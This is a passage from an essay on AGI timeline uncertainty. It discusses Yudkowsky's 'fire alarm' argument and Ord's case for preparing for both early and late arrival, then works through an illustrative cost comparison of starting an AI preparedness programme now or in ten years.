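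Yudkowsky picked these cases because the experts were too pessimistic, so the cases can't show how often technologies arrive without warning. The AI pioneers of the 1960s were too optimistic. But the cases show that even when a leading expert confidently says a technology is 50 years away, it may arrive much sooner.

AI has already reached several milestones that people had suggested would mean AGI was close. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists winning at chess, winning at Go and passing a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. When AI achieved these, there was no wide agreement that AGI was close.

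Events since 2022 only partly support Yudkowsky. After ChatGPT's release, legislators proposed many more AI bills and researchers moved their forecasts earlier, so people can respond to a sign before they agree on what it means. But 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) finds that the year's evidence hasn't settled the main disputes between those who expect AGI soon and those who don't.

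A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to prepare. Two years' notice might be enough to pass a law, but not to train a generation of teachers. Governments could make better use of short warnings by choosing their response in advance. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay commented that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. A government could similarly decide now to open a retraining fund once AI can complete month-long office projects without help.

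Brain augmentation is more likely than strong AI to come with warning, because patients will probably use implants for years before healthy people can. It is therefore more reasonable to wait before writing rules on enhanced memory than before writing rules on strong AI.

### Planning for early and late dates together

Ord argues that most people should forecast a wide range of years rather than settle on an early or late date, because informed experts disagree so much. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away.

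Ord warns against two mistakes. One is to pick whichever plausible date is convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal, because experts also consider it plausible that it won't. The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty goes away. Ord thinks that will happen only once AI is already transforming the world, and by then only the crudest responses will be left.

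Even one person's forecast can call for several plans. Ord divides Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for the arrival of transformative AI by US presidential term: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

Ord therefore wants governments, academics and civil society to do more for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because that is when the world will be least prepared. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting late arrival. These are some of his examples of work that takes years to pay off:

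- founding a research field, an organisation or a movement
- writing a book or completing a PhD
- doing foundational research
- changing career, or rising to a senior position in government
- training promising students

This work would achieve little if transformative AI arrived in 2028, but could achieve a great deal by 2040. Ord says Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance" about ten years ago, and it now employs hundreds of people. But Ord's examples are all successes, and many new fields and organisations fail.

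The risk of finishing too late often reduces the value of slow work less than people expect. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and that transformative AI has about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. If the book would be worthless once such AI arrived, it would still keep about 80% of its expected value. A quicker project is better only if it would achieve more than about 80% as much as the book would if it came in time.

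That calculation leaves out some advantages of quick work. Ord notes that few people work on AI risk today, so an extra person probably achieves more now than later. Quick work is also likely to stay useful if AI comes late, whereas a half-finished PhD is little help if AI comes early. Taking all this into account, he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time.

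### Starting now or waiting ten years

A government programme to prepare schools and workers for strong AI that takes 13 years would finish at the end of 2039 if it started at the end of 2026, and at the end of 2049 if it started ten years later. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. If the chance rises evenly between those dates, it is about 38% by the end of 2049.

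The other figures are invented:

- The programme costs $20 billion. The government has to carry it out even if AI arrives first, so it pays in every case.
- If AI arrives before the programme is finished, the country suffers $100 billion of harm, which counts the same whenever it happens.
- Money earns 4% a year above inflation until the government spends it. Paying $20 billion ten years later therefore costs $20 billion ÷ 1.04¹⁰, or about $13.5 billion, in today's terms.

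The expected total is the cost of the programme plus the chance of finishing too late multiplied by the harm. In billions of dollars:

Start now: 20 + 0.20 × 100 = 40

Wait ten years: 13.5 + 0.38 × 100 = 51.5

Starting now is better by $11.5 billion. Waiting saves $6.5 billion, but it raises the chance of finishing too late by 18 percentage points, which costs $18 billion on average. The saving is always about 32% of the programme's cost, so waiting becomes the better choice once the programme costs more than about $55 billion.

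If work done after 2036 is twice as effective, the result depends on whether that work costs half as much or takes half as long. A six-and-a-half-year programme would finish in mid-2043, with about a 26% chance that AI had already arrived.

| Choice | Programme cost today | Chance of finishing too late | Expected total | Waiting is better if the programme's full price is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
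| Start now | $20 billion | 20% | $40 billion | – |
| Wait, work no better | $13.5 billion | 38% | $51.5 billion | $55 billion |
| Wait, half the cost | $6.8 billion | 38% | $44.8 billion | $27 billion |
| Wait, half the time | $13.5 billion | 26% | $39.5 billion | $18 billion |
| Wait, half the cost and half the time | $6.8 billion | 26% | $32.8 billion | $9 billion |

For a $20 billion programme, halving the cost alone doesn't make waiting better. Halving the time alone makes the two choices almost equal, and halving both makes waiting clearly better. Speed matters more because the harm is much larger than the cost. But a government can't be sure today that later work will be faster, since training a teacher, for example, may take as long in 2036 as it does now.

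The choice depends on the chance that AI arrives between the two finishing dates. The 20% chance by 2039 doesn't affect it, because if AI arrives that soon the government is too late either way. If the work gets no better, waiting is the right choice for the $20 billion programme when the chance of AI arriving between the two dates is below about 6.5 percentage points. Someone who agrees with Ng that dangerous AI is hundreds of years away would put that chance far lower, so his conclusion is reasonable if his date is right.

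The calculation discounts later harm less than later spending, which favours starting early. Discounting both at 4% would roughly halve the cost of the extra risk, and waiting would then be better for programmes costing more than about $28 billion. The calculation also assumes that an unfinished programme has no value, which favours waiting. If AI arrived in 2034, a country eight years into its programme would probably cope better than one that had not begun.

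The calculation also assumes a government that waits ten years will then start. Yudkowsky recalls that in MIRI's early fundraising, people who planned to donate "next year" often still planned to donate "next year" a year later.

A government can also start the slow part now and the expensive part later. Suppose the first ten years of the programme are planning and training that cost $3 billion now, and the remaining $17 billion is due in 2036. Starting now would cost about $14.5 billion in today's terms, for an expected total of $34.5 billion, compared with about $48 billion if the whole programme began ten years later. In 2036 the government would know more about the likely date and the machines, and it could still redesign or cancel the $17 billion part.
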